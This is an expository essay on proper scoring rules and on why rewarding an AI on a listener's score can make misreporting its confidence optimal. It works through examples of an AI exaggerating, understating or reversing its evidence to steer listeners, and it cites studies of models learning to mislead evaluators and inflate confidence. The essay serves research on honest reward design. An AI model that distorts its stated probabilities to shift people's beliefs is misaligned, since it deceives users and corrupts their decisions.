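# Why rewarding an AI on other people's proper scores is not itself a proper incentive

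## Proper scoring rules, and what changes when someone else is scored

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives them a lower expected score. Weather forecasters, forecasting tournaments and, more recently, AI developers use such rules because they remove the incentive to exaggerate or hedge. That guarantee applies only when whoever states the probability also receives the score. Some researchers have instead rewarded an AI on the scores that people earn after reading what it wrote. The rule is still proper for the people, but it may not be proper for the AI, in which case the AI can gain by overstating or understating what it believes.

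### Two scores, and why honesty wins under both

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 for an event, such as a 0.7 chance of rain tomorrow. Let r be the stated probability, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, (r − Y)². The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. A forecast of 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and a log score of 0.36 if it rains (−ln 0.7) and 1.20 if it stays dry (−ln 0.3). The two scores differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who states 1.0 and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score.

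In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Brier with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956. They also warn that some authors treat high scores as good and others treat low scores as good. Here both scores are losses, so lower is better, and a reward is minus the loss.

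Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a client asks a forecaster for the probability r of an event, then pays her r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not. If she believes the probability is 0.7, her expected payment is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest at r = 1, so she does best by claiming a certainty she does not have. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) introduces the subject with a similar example, a weather forecaster whose payment scheme gives her an incentive to lie. It uses "proper" only for rules under which the honest report is the single best one, where most authors would write "strictly proper". The distinction has some practical importance because a rule that always pays zero is proper in the weaker sense, even though honesty earns no more than any other report.

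The proof for the Brier score takes three lines. Call the AI's own probability for the event, given everything it knows, its estimate, p. Call the probability it states its report, r. The event happens with probability p, so the expected loss is

p(r − 1)² + (1 − p)r²
= r² − 2pr + p
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not contain r, so the report cannot change it. It is the expected loss that remains because the event is uncertain, 0.21 when p is 0.7. The other term, (r − p)², is the excess loss, and it is zero only when the report equals the estimate. This is true for every p, as it must be for the reward to be proper. A reward that made honesty optimal at 0.7 but not at 0.2 would not be proper.

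For the log score, the expected loss is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope with respect to r is (r − p) / (r(1 − r)), which is negative when the report r is below the estimate p and positive when it is above, so the loss has its only minimum at r = p. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general result that the expected loss under any proper score is the sum of an entropy, which the forecaster cannot affect, and a divergence, which is zero when the report is honest. For the log score, these are the Shannon entropy of the estimate and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimate and the report.

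| Report, when the estimate is 0.7 | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite |

The expected Brier penalty is the same whether a forecaster reports a probability 0.2 above or 0.2 below what they actually believe. The expected log penalty is larger for the error towards certainty. Under both rules, the honest report has the best expected score.

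### Scoring a model's own forecasts

Recent work on training language models to state sound probabilities mostly applies these results directly, using an own-score reward, which equals the score of the AI's own report. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) starts from the reward that developers commonly use for reasoning models, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. That reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so a lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model knew. Adding a proper score for the confidence that the model states with its answer gives it an incentive to state its actual confidence.

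Proper scores with the same optimum can produce somewhat different forecasters in a finite training run. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, once under each of five strictly proper scores, with the same data, optimiser and number of training steps. On 965 held-out questions, the untrained model had a mean Brier loss of 0.186, and the five trained versions ranged from 0.165 to 0.173. The Brier-trained model had the lowest Brier loss and the log-trained model the best calibration, meaning that its stated probabilities came closest to the observed frequencies. But over three repeated runs of those two conditions, the log-trained model had a slightly lower Brier loss too (0.1651 against 0.1662). Turtel and colleagues' decision to leave out the customary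 penalty for drifting away from the starting model is worth copying, since the penalty would trade forecast quality against closeness to the old behaviour and so weaken the incentive to be honest.

### When the score belongs to the listener

Under a listener-score reward, the AI states its probability to a listener, who is a real or simulated person. The listener then forms their own probability, and the developer rewards the AI according to the listener's score instead of its own. Three quantities can now differ: the AI's estimate p, its report r, and the listener's final belief b, which is the listener's probability after hearing the AI.

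An AI needs only a motive to report a confidence that differs from its estimate. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an AI that states its confidence to a user to increase engagement or revenue rather than to be accurate. In the experiments, the language-model agent inflated its confidence in nearly every state of the game. In the paper's model, an agent that expects to fail also has a motive to lower its stated confidence, so that the user turns it down and never observes the failure.

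A listener's final belief often differs from the AI's report, because listeners have prior views and trust an AI to varying degrees. Someone who hears "0.7" may well end up at 0.6. The response function g maps the report r to the final belief b, so that b = g(r). A real conversation contains arguments as well as numbers, but a single number is enough to show where the incentive changes.

The Brier proof goes through as before, with b in the place of r. Seen from the AI's side, the listener's expected loss is

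(b − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when the listener ends at the AI's estimate. That is a result about where the listener should finish, and it leaves open what the AI should say to get them there. The AI chooses r and affects b only through g. If the listener adopts whatever the AI states, b equals r and the two rewards coincide. Otherwise the listener-score reward is proper only if, at every estimate, no other report would leave the listener closer to p than the honest one does.

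*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) scores a judge, who listens to debaters and states a probability for each answer. The score is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each round of debate. The deduction does not depend on the stated probability, so the rule stays strictly proper and the judge has no reason to misreport. Rewarding a debater by the same formula would not guarantee an incentive for the debater to be honest, because the debater picks arguments and the judge picks the probability.

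### Why a designer might want this reward anyway

A forecast is useful because of what people do with it. Under an own-score reward, an AI with excellent estimates still earns full reward when readers misunderstand or ignore them, even though those readers are no better off. A listener-score reward prevents this by scoring the readers' estimates instead.

Theory also supports using a proper score for this purpose. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, points out that proper scores both reward truthful reports and measure how well a rational decision-maker does with the help of a prediction. Suppose the listener can pay a premium c to insure against a loss of 1, and buys whenever b is greater than c. Their regret, compared with acting in hindsight, is 1 − c if the event happens and they have no cover, and c if they bought cover and it does not happen. Averaged over premiums spread evenly between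 0 and 1, the regret is (1 − b)²/2 when the event happens and b²/2 when it does not, which is exactly half the Brier loss. So if the listener acts sensibly on their beliefs, a reward based on their Brier score is a reward for better decisions over a wide range of stakes.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) built a reward on this idea in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. Their motivating example is a doctor who reads an AI-written clinical note and then chooses a treatment. Tracing the results of real decisions back to the text would be hard, so they scored the reader's forecast instead. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small language model, to write paragraphs with stated levels of confidence. The main reward was the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader, given the paragraph, assigned to the correct answer to a related question. In tests with human and simulated readers,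 the trained model led to better-calibrated forecasts than versions tuned for factual accuracy, and its accuracy matched or exceeded theirs.

Band and colleagues prove that, when the reward is at its maximum, the user's forecast b equals the true distribution of answers. This does not by itself constrain the report r. In their evaluations, they also instructed readers to ignore their prior knowledge of the answer. That instruction suits their interest in users who rely heavily on the model, but it also pushes the response function towards b = r, where there is least to gain from distorting the report.

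Rewards for agreement or attitude change have a cruder defect. Let q be the base rate, the probability that the listener starts from before hearing the AI, usually how often such events happen. A reward for moving the listener upwards is b − q, and Y appears nowhere in it. Convincing someone of a falsehood earns as much as convincing them of a truth. The evidence on such rewards is fairly consistent:

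- *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied training on human approval. Approval rose by 9.4% on a question-answering task and 14.3% in programming, while correctness barely moved and evaluators accepted more wrong outputs as right.
- Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a reward model to predict belief change and used it to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect of open-source models. Across the study, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.
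- *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that training on belief shift alone substantially increased misaligned behaviour, and traced this to a reward that favours whatever produces larger shifts, by fair means or otherwise.

A listener's proper score depends on the outcome Y, so misleading the listener about the event lowers the AI's expected reward. But including the outcome isn't enough to make a score proper. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) trains a model that explains which of several images people prefer, and part of the reward depends on how far a frozen second model's probability for the correct image exceeds 0.5. With two images and an estimated probability of 0.7 that a given one is correct, the expected value of that part is proportional to 0.7(b − 0.5) for any b above 0.5, where b is the listener's probability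 for that image. This is largest when the listener is certain. The method did improve accuracy at picking the right image, which was its purpose. A designer who wants people to hold sound probabilities needs to start with a score that is proper for the listener, then address the incentive it gives the speaker.

### One example to carry forward

Suppose the AI's estimate is 0.7. The listener starts at 0.5 and moves halfway to whatever the AI states. The weight on advice, w, is the share of the distance from the starting probability to the report that the listener moves, here 0.5, and the response function is

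b = q + w(r − q) = 0.5 + 0.5(r − 0.5).

When the AI honestly reports 0.7, the listener ends up at 0.6. If the AI is rewarded on its own score, its expected Brier loss is 0.21, which is the minimum, so no other report would do better. If it is rewarded on the listener's score, the expected loss is 0.22, because the listener's 0.1 shortfall adds 0.1², or 0.01. The log score gives the same ordering, with an expected loss of 0.632 under the listener-score reward and the minimum of 0.611 under the own-score reward.

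The honest report reduced the listener's excess Brier loss from 0.04 to 0.01. The AI can remove the remaining 0.01 by reporting 0.9 while still believing 0.7.

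## Testing whether the reward makes honest reporting optimal

The halfway listener in that example gives the AI a reason to exaggerate. Whether other listeners do the same depends on their response function g. A designer can check by writing the AI's reward in terms of its report and testing whether the result is a proper scoring rule.

Let S(b, 1) be the reward when the listener's final belief is b and the event happens, and S(b, 0) the reward when it does not. Under the Brier score these are −(1 − b)² and −b². The AI can change b only through its report r, so its expected reward is

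p S(g(r), 1) + (1 − p) S(g(r), 0).

We call this the composite reward. Under the Brier score, as already shown, it is highest when the listener's final belief is as close as possible to p. The reward is therefore proper for the listener's final belief, but may not be for the probability the AI reports.

### The identity test

If S is strictly proper, honesty is the AI's only best report at every estimate if and only if g(r) = r for every r, meaning that the listener adopts whatever probability the AI states. When g(r) = r for every r, the composite reward is S, so honesty is the only best report. The proof of the converse, derived here, needs only the definition of a strictly proper score. Suppose that honesty is the only best report at every estimate.

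1. Let x be any final belief that some report produces, say x = g(s). An AI whose estimate is x can report s and leave the listener at exactly x. Because S is strictly proper, no other final belief earns as much. The honest report, x, must do equally well, so it must also leave the listener at x. Hence g(x) = x.
2. For any estimate p, g(p) is a belief that some report produces. Hence g(g(p)) = g(p).
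3. If two different reports produced the same final belief, an AI whose estimate matched one of them could state the other at no cost, and honesty would not be the only best report. So different reports must produce different beliefs. But the reports g(p) and p produce the same belief, so they must be the same number, and g(p) = p.

The equation g(g(p)) = g(p) also gives a practical check. The designer tells one listener 0.7, records the probability that listener ends up with, and tells a fresh listener that probability. In the running example, the first listener ends at 0.6 and the second at 0.55. If the reward passed the test, the second listener would have stayed at 0.6. With real people, the designer would need averages over many listeners and a range of probabilities. The listeners should also hear the same kind of arguments that the AI will use, since arguments affect the response too.

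A second version of the test needs only the rewards, not the listener's beliefs. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) cites Savage's 1971 result that proper scores correspond to convex functions of the forecaster's belief. The convex function is the expected reward for honest reporting, and its slope at each belief p must equal the reward paid when the event happens minus the reward paid when it does not. For the halfway listener, the expected reward for honesty is 0.75p² − 0.75p − 0.0625. This function is convex, but its slope at 0.7 is 0.30, while the two rewards (−0.16 and −0.36) differ by only 0.20. The gap of 0.10 is the rate at which the AI's expected reward rises as it moves its report up from 0.7, so the gap's sign shows whether the AI gains by reporting too high or too low.

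A failed test shows that the AI has an incentive to misreport, but the incentive may be small. Under the Brier score, if some report would bring the listener exactly to p, the AI gains (g(p) − p)² by using it instead of the honest one. If the honest report leaves the listener 0.02 away from p, the gain is 0.0004, which is so small that the AI might never learn to misreport in a noisy training run.

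### When honesty ties with other reports

Some listeners fail the identity test without giving the AI a reason to mislead them. For example, someone who rounds every report to the nearest tenth treats 0.68 and 0.72 alike. Under the Brier score, an AI whose estimate is 0.72 can't do better than report it, but it loses nothing by reporting 0.68, so the reward is proper but not strictly proper. In the extreme case, the listener never changes their forecast. Every report then earns the same reward, so honest reporting is optimal only because every report is, and training gives the AI no reason to prefer it.

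Whether honest reporting is optimal can depend on the score. Suppose the AI's estimate is 0.04 and the listener rounds it to 0. Under the Brier score, the expected loss is 0.04, and honesty is still optimal because a report that rounds to 0.1 would raise it to 0.042. Under the log score, leaving the listener at 0 gives an infinite expected loss, so the AI does better by saying 0.1.

The proof also assumes that the AI can hold and report any probability. Restricting those probabilities can keep honest reporting optimal even when the listener discounts the report. Suppose the AI's estimate is always 0.2 or 0.8, and it can report only those two numbers. A listener who moves halfway from 0.5 to the report ends at 0.35 or 0.65. An AI whose estimate is 0.8 expects a better score if the listener ends at 0.65, so it reports 0.8. The listener is still underconfident, but the AI has no better report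 available.

Developers usually train against many listeners at once, so the AI maximises the composite reward averaged over all of them. Individual departures from the identity can then cancel. If half the listeners end 0.1 above whatever they hear and half end 0.1 below, the average excess Brier loss is (r − p)² + 0.01, at least away from 0 and 1, and honesty is the only best report. Discounting does not cancel like this. Suppose listeners have different base rates q and put different weights w on advice, with every w between 0 and 1. At the honest report, the slope of the expected reward is proportional to the average of w(1 − w)(p − q) over the listeners. Unless every listener either adopts the report or ignores it, that average is zero for at most one value of p.

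### Two assumptions about the reward

The test assumes that the AI maximises the expected value of a strictly proper S, just as classical scoring theory assumes that a human forecaster is risk-neutral. Reinforcement learning fits this assumption reasonably well if the developer passes the score on unaltered. But if the developer caps the log loss at 1 to keep training stable, the score is no longer proper, and honest reporting is not optimal even when the listener adopts whatever the AI reports. With such a listener, an AI whose estimate is 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.55 if it reports 0.7 and 0.30 if it reports 1.

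The other assumption is that the report does not change the event. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies forecasts that do change the event, such as a prediction of inflation that raises prices by leading people to buy early. In one of his models, the event's true probability moves a fraction α of the way towards the forecast. He proves that honesty is then not a local optimum under any strictly proper score, unless the original probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. With the quadratic score, no penalty for misreporting and α = 0.1, his formula gives a best report of 0.725 for an event that would otherwise have probability 0.7. A listener who adopts every report would not remove this incentive, because it comes from making the outcome easier to predict. The identity test therefore works better for questions whose answers the listener cannot affect, such as tomorrow's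 weather, than for questions about the listener's own future conduct.

### Paying the forecaster a share of the client's result

Scoring theory has long had a positive result for a similar arrangement. A client chooses an action, the payoff depends on the action and the outcome, and the forecaster receives a share. Let u(a, y) be the client's payoff from action a when the outcome is y, and let a(r) be the best action for someone who believes r. Paid in proportion to u(a(r), Y), the forecaster expects

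p u(a(r), 1) + (1 − p) u(a(r), 0).

No action does better than a(p) when the probability is p, so reporting p is a best choice. It may tie with other reports, because many probabilities can lead to the same action.

Dawid (2006), in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, constructs a proper score from any outcome space, action space and loss function. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) presents the idea as a "revelation principle", in which the forecaster reports a belief and the scoring rule simulates the best decision for that belief, then awards the resulting utility. Brehmer and Gneiting (2019), in *Properization*, use the same construction to turn improper scores into proper ones, subject to some regularity conditions. In all three, a formula converts the stated probability into the best action for that probability. Under a listener-score reward, a listener chooses the action instead,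 and may treat a report of 0.7 as though it were 0.6.

In the insurance example, suppose cover against a loss of 1 costs 0.65 and the AI's estimate is 0.7. The listener should buy, because the expected loss is greater than the price. But the halfway listener hears 0.7, ends at 0.6 and declines. An AI with a share in the listener's result would do better to report a number above 0.8, which moves the listener above 0.65 and leads them to buy. So sharing the payoff aligns the AI with the listener's interests, but it makes honesty optimal only if the listener acts on the report as stated.

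John McCarthy reached a version of the payoff-sharing result in 1956, while working out how to pay a weatherman who also decides which costly experiments to run. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described the solution as "selling the weatherman our business" plus a fair side bet on the weather. The weatherman then gains from good information exactly as the owner would, so he runs the experiments the owner would have chosen. McCarthy added that a colleague, Gleason, had found an error affecting the case of just two possible weathers, but said he never understood exactly what the issue was. The argument above does not depend on McCarthy's paper.

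When an AI recommends an action as well as forecasting its result, a Brier score on the forecast can reward a bad recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider a principal who always follows the expert's recommendation and sees only the outcome of the action she takes. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes, while a poor action always leads to the same bad one. In their version of the Brier score, where higher is better, an honest forecast earns 0.1 on average for the best action and 1 for the poor one. The expert therefore scores higher by recommending the poor action, even though the principal accepts everything the expert tells her.

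Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the rules that avoid this problem are those that give or sell the expert shares in the principal's project. Offering shares at a range of prices also reveals the project's expected value, since the expert buys until the price exceeds what he thinks a share is worth. But apart from the recommendation and any private evidence that the principal will observe, such a rule can strictly elicit only the expected value. For instance, it cannot also give the expert a strict incentive to report his honest probability of a particular outcome.

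Forecasters may also care about what the client does. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) shows that the payment and the expert's own stake must add up to a proper score, and that the expert must know how the client turns forecasts into decisions. For an AI, a second reward can act as the stake. A developer might add a bonus of 0.1 times the listener's final belief to the Brier reward, perhaps because confident customers buy more. If the listener adopts every report, the AI then does best by reporting 0.05 above its estimate. The designer therefore has to test the total reward, including every term that depends on the listener.

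### Paying experts for a supervisor's improvement

*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest positive result for rewarding one party on another's score. Its mechanism is designed to pay experts for explaining their forecasts, because a score on the forecast alone does not compensate them for that effort. Experts with private information about a yes-or-no event arrive one at a time. Each sees everything that earlier experts submitted, then gives a supervisor a probability and, optionally, a written rationale. After each submission, the supervisor states her updated probability. Once the outcome is known, she receives a log score for her probability at every step, measured against the prior. Each expert receives the change in the supervisor's log score from the previous step to their own, multiplied by a weight.

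Three theorems carry the argument about honest beliefs:

- Theorem 4 shows that the supervisor does best by stating what she really believes, whatever the experts do. This follows directly from her own proper score.
- Theorem 5 shows that, if all the experts are truthful, the supervisor ends at exactly the latest expert's stated probability. That expert has seen everything she has seen and has private information as well, so she has no basis for disagreeing.
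- Theorem 8 combines these results into an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. An expert who misstates a probability will be believed, so the supervisor's score becomes a proper score of the expert's own report. The earlier score that the mechanism subtracts is already fixed, and the expert does best by telling the truth.

In terms of the identity test, Theorem 5 establishes that g(r) = r. Suppose the supervisor is at 0.5 and the expert's estimate is 0.7. If she adopts his report, an honest 0.7 improves her expected log score by 0.082, while reporting 0.9 worsens it by 0.071. Under the same payment formula, if she moves only halfway to his report, an honest 0.7 improves her expected score by 0.061, while reporting 0.9 improves it by 0.082.

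If a supervisor would adopt an expert's probability without a rationale, the expert has no reason to spend effort writing one. The supervisor forecasts better with rationales, so she commits in advance to ignoring any report without one. The weight on her score must also be large enough to make the effort worthwhile. If the effort of writing a rationale lowers an expert's payoff by 1 and the expert expects to improve the supervisor's log score by 0.082, the weight must exceed about 12. The guarantee of honesty is weaker for the rationale's content than for the probability.

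Theorem 5 assumes a common prior: everyone starts from the same probability and knows it. Suppose the expert starts at 0.5 and the supervisor at 0.2. Evidence that takes the expert to 0.7 multiplies the odds by 7/3. If the supervisor extracts that evidence from his report and applies it correctly to her own prior, she ends at 0.37. The expert still believes 0.7, so he expects a higher payment if he reports about 0.90, which brings her to 0.7. The payment therefore gives him a reason to exaggerate his evidence to overcome her prior, even though neither of them has made a mistake in reasoning.

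The supervisor in the model also has no private information. Srinivasan and colleagues say that this assumption is easy to relax, which seems right if she can combine the two sources correctly. Suppose both start at 0.5, the expert's evidence supports 0.7, and she has separate evidence that doubles the odds. She should end at 0.82. Her final belief then differs from his report, but honesty remains optimal for an expert who does not know what her evidence shows, because an honest report leads her to the correct probability whatever that evidence is. The identity test applies to listeners whose final belief depends on the report alone. If a listener has her own evidence, her final belief should instead be compared with the probability that an honest report and her evidence jointly support.

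The difficulty arises when the sources overlap. If the expert's 0.7 already includes the evidence that doubled the odds, the supervisor counts it twice and ends at 0.82 when she should be at 0.7. An expert who foresees this would report 0.54. In this model, rationales address the overlap by letting later readers discount what they already know. I expect this problem to be common for an AI advising the public, because the AI and the listener have often read the same news, and a bare probability doesn't show which parts of it the AI has counted.

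Each expert in the model reports only once, but in a conversation one AI may speak at every step. If all the weights are equal, its rewards add up to the total change in the supervisor's score, so it gains nothing by misleading the supervisor and then correcting the error. With unequal weights, it can gain from doing this. Suppose the second step carries twice the weight of the first, the supervisor believes each report in turn, and the AI's estimate is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 at both steps earns 0.082. Reporting 0.3 and then 0.7 earns 0.42, because the AI lowers the supervisor's score at the low weight and raises it at the high one.

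Srinivasan and colleagues suggest using language models as supervisors and list experimental validation as future work. Their proof assumes that the supervisor behaves as their theoretical model requires, so it is not evidence that real readers will adopt an AI's probabilities.

### Can the listener learn the AI's code?

One objection is that sensible listeners will learn to correct for the AI's exaggeration. If it says 0.9 whenever it believes 0.7, people who track outcomes will notice that such events happen about 70% of the time and adjust. This objection is correct but limited. *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* analyses forecasters who exaggerate towards 0 or 1 to beat a rival. A decision-maker who takes their reports at face value appears overconfident, but one who adjusts appropriately can still be well calibrated.

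Adjustment protects the listener's beliefs, but it does not make the AI's reports honest. The usual starting point is Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of strategic communication, in which an informed sender advises a receiver who then acts. When the two share the same interests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender tells the truth and the receiver believes it. This honest equilibrium exists under a listener-score reward, because the AI and the listener both do best when the listener's final belief is p.

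Honest reporting is only one of many equilibria. Any code that gives each estimate its own report works equally well once the listener can decode it. The AI could say 0.3 to mean 0.7 and 0.7 to mean 0.3, and neither side would gain by changing alone. There is also an equilibrium in which the AI's reports carry no information and the listener ignores them. Theorem 8 in *Tell Me Why* likewise proves that a truthful equilibrium exists but does not show that it is the only one.

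The exaggeration can persist even after the listener learns from the AI's record. The halfway listener starts by discounting an honest AI too heavily. Training then teaches the AI to report 2p − 0.5 when its estimate p is between 0.25 and 0.75, so a report of 0.9 means an estimate of 0.7. A listener who studies the AI's record will now find that moving halfway is exactly right, so neither she nor the AI has any reason to change.

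The code that emerges probably depends on where training starts. A language model has learned from ordinary text that "70%" means roughly seven times in ten. Listeners who take its numbers literally would reinforce that usage, but listeners who discount them from the start would pull the AI away from it before anyone has learned a shared code.

This hurts people who don't know the code. A newcomer who takes 0.9 literally when the AI's estimate is 0.7 has an expected Brier loss of 0.25, the same as someone who never consulted the AI and stayed at 0.5. An experienced listener who hears 0.9 reads it as 0.7 and has the minimum expected loss of 0.21. Newcomers include anyone who reads a forwarded copy of the answer and any program that takes the stated probability as input. If none of them took part in training, the reward never included their losses.

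## Predicting whether the AI will exaggerate or retreat to the base rate

A Brier-rewarded AI does best when the listener's final belief is as close as possible to the AI's own estimate, p. If higher reports lead to higher beliefs, the AI gains by reporting more than p when an honest report would leave the listener below p, and less than p when it would leave her above p. Reporting more than p is exaggeration if p is above the base rate and a retreat to the base rate if p is below it. The reverse is true of reporting less than p.

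We find the size of the distortion by solving g(r) = p for r. If no report solves it, we use the one that brings g(r) closest to p. The table shows the results for six cases, assuming the AI has learned how the listener responds.

| Listener | Estimate (the honest report) | Belief after honest report | Best report | Belief after best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves halfway from 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
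| Moves halfway from 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Adopts reports of 0.8 or more, otherwise stays at 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Starts at 0.2, where the AI started at 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Starts at 0.1 and doubles the weight of evidence | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Has already counted the AI's evidence, base rate 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

### Listeners who move too little

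If the listener moves a share w of the way from the base rate q to the report, solving q + w(r − q) = p gives

r = q + (p − q)/w.

The AI multiplies the distance between its estimate and the base rate by 1/w, where w is the weight the listener gives its report. If the base rate is 0.5 and the listener moves halfway towards the report (w = 0.5), the AI reports 0.9 when its estimate is 0.7, and 0.3 when its estimate is 0.4. A more trusting listener, with w = 0.8, gives the AI less reason to exaggerate, so it reports 0.75 when its estimate is 0.7.

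A report cannot exceed 1, and for the halfway listener the formula reaches 1 at an estimate of 0.75. For any estimate at or above that, the AI reports 1 and the listener ends at 0.75. Honest reports of 0.8 and 0.95 would have left her at 0.65 and 0.725, which are further from the estimates but still distinguish between them. Learning how the AI converts estimates into reports does not help her here, because she cannot tell from any track record whether a particular 1 stands for 0.76 or 0.99.

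Economists study similar problems as non-Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender tries to influence a receiver who does not update her beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) gives the introductory example of a doctor who has the patient's interests at heart but knows that the patient reacts too little to bad news. An AI under a listener-score reward is in a similar position. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) proves that a single message cannot push such a receiver's probability for any outcome below 1 − w times its starting value. If the halfway listener starts at 0.5, a message can move her only within the range 0.25 to 0.75. If she starts at 0.1, the range is 0.05 to 0.55, so the AI has much less room to lower her belief than to raise it.

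Repeating a report gets past this limit, provided the listener treats each repetition as a new reason to move. If she starts at 0.5 and moves halfway to each report, three honest reports of 0.9 take her to 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.85. Azrieli and Das show that when sender and receiver share the same goals, a sequence of messages helps whenever the best single message leads to a lower payoff than full knowledge of the truth would. In one of their examples, the receiver can decline to bet, or bet on either of two outcomes and win 1 or lose 2, so she bets only if her probability for one outcome reaches 2/3. If she starts at 0.5 and gives each message a weight of 0.2, one message revealing the outcome takes her to 0.6, and she declines. A second takes her to 0.68, and she bets.

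An AI in a conversation can therefore repeat itself instead of exaggerating, but it still has a reason to exaggerate if the conversation is short. If one honest report of 0.7 has moved the halfway listener to 0.6, an AI with one turn left does best by saying 0.8.

In most persuasion models, the sender chooses what evidence to collect and the receiver knows how it was collected, so the sender cannot simply state a false number. De Clippel and Zhang describe an employee who wants his manager's confidence in a project to reach 0.8 but not exceed it, because above 0.8 she would give the project to a colleague. If she starts at 0.5 and moves only nine-tenths of the way to the probability the evidence supports, he needs evidence that supports 0.83. The formula above gives the same number (0.5 + 0.3/0.9), but the employee reaches it through a more decisive investigation, while an AI that can state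 any probability can reach it by overstating the evidence it already has.

The employee also does better with this manager than with one who updates correctly, with an expected payoff of 0.30 instead of 0.25. This can happen only because his goals differ from hers. Azrieli and Das point out that when the sender and receiver share goals, the sender never does worse with a receiver who updates correctly. An AI rewarded on its listener's score shares the listener's goal, so it gains from compensating for the listener's bias but has no reason to prefer a biased listener.

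### Underreaction on a different scale

The limit on a single message comes from assuming that the listener moves a fixed share of the distance in probability. She might instead discount the strength of the evidence. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and the evidence ratio is the factor by which evidence multiplies them, such as the 7/3 that takes a listener from 0.5 to 0.7. A listener who gives evidence half its proper weight in log-odds applies the square root of that ratio. Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, calls this kind of discounting geometric underreaction, and moving a fixed share of the distance linear underreaction.

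After an honest report of 0.7, the two listeners end at nearly the same probability, 0.600 for the linear listener and 0.604 for the geometric one. Yet the AI's best report at that estimate is 0.90 for the linear listener and 0.84 for the geometric one. At an estimate of 0.9, its best report is 1 for the linear listener and about 0.99 for the geometric one, who then ends at exactly 0.9. With the geometric listener, the AI never has to give the same report for different estimates, although the reports may differ too little for people to notice. A designer who wants to predict what happens to confident estimates therefore needs to measure how listeners respond to confident reports as well as moderate ones.

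The form of underreaction also affects whether the AI gains from splitting its evidence into several messages. Kobayashi proves that a sender facing geometric underreaction can do no better with two rounds of evidence than with one. Under linear underreaction, two rounds are strictly better in some settings.

Some listeners disregard anything that sounds uncertain. Suppose one such listener adopts any report of 0.8 or more and otherwise stays at 0.5. When the AI's estimate is 0.7, an honest report leaves her at 0.5, with an excess Brier loss of 0.04. A report of 0.8 reduces that loss to 0.01. The AI therefore reports 0.8 for every estimate between 0.65 and 0.8. Below 0.65, the AI does best if she stays at 0.5, and any report under 0.8 has that effect. Above 0.8, the AI does best by reporting honestly, so a developer who tested it only at estimates of 0.9 would not detect the exaggeration.

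### Listeners who start from a different probability

An AI has the same reason to exaggerate as the expert whose supervisor started from a lower probability. Suppose again that the AI starts at 0.5 and the listener at 0.2, but the evidence ratio is now 3, so the AI's estimate is 0.75. The listener moves to 0.43 if the AI reports this ratio honestly, and to 0.75 if it reports a ratio of 12. The AI therefore gains by inflating the ratio by a factor of 4, which is its starting odds divided by the listener's. This factor doesn't depend on the evidence, so even an AI with no evidence would gain by inventing some with a ratio of 4.

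If the listener starts at 0.8 instead, an honest report of the evidence moves her to 0.92. To bring her down to 0.75, the AI would have to present evidence for the event as mild evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio of 0.75. To counter the listener's starting point, the AI may exaggerate, understate or reverse its evidence.

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study persuasion when the two parties start from different probabilities. De Clippel and Zhang restate their belief formula as one case of a more general model. The listener's final odds are the odds of the AI's estimate, multiplied by her starting odds and divided by the AI's starting odds. The same calculation applies to a listener who neglects base rates. If the base rate is 0.1 and she gives it half its proper weight in log-odds, she behaves as though she had started at 0.25. As Kobayashi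 notes, even an uninformative message then moves her towards 0.5, so an AI that agrees with the base rate would have to argue against the event to keep her at 0.1.

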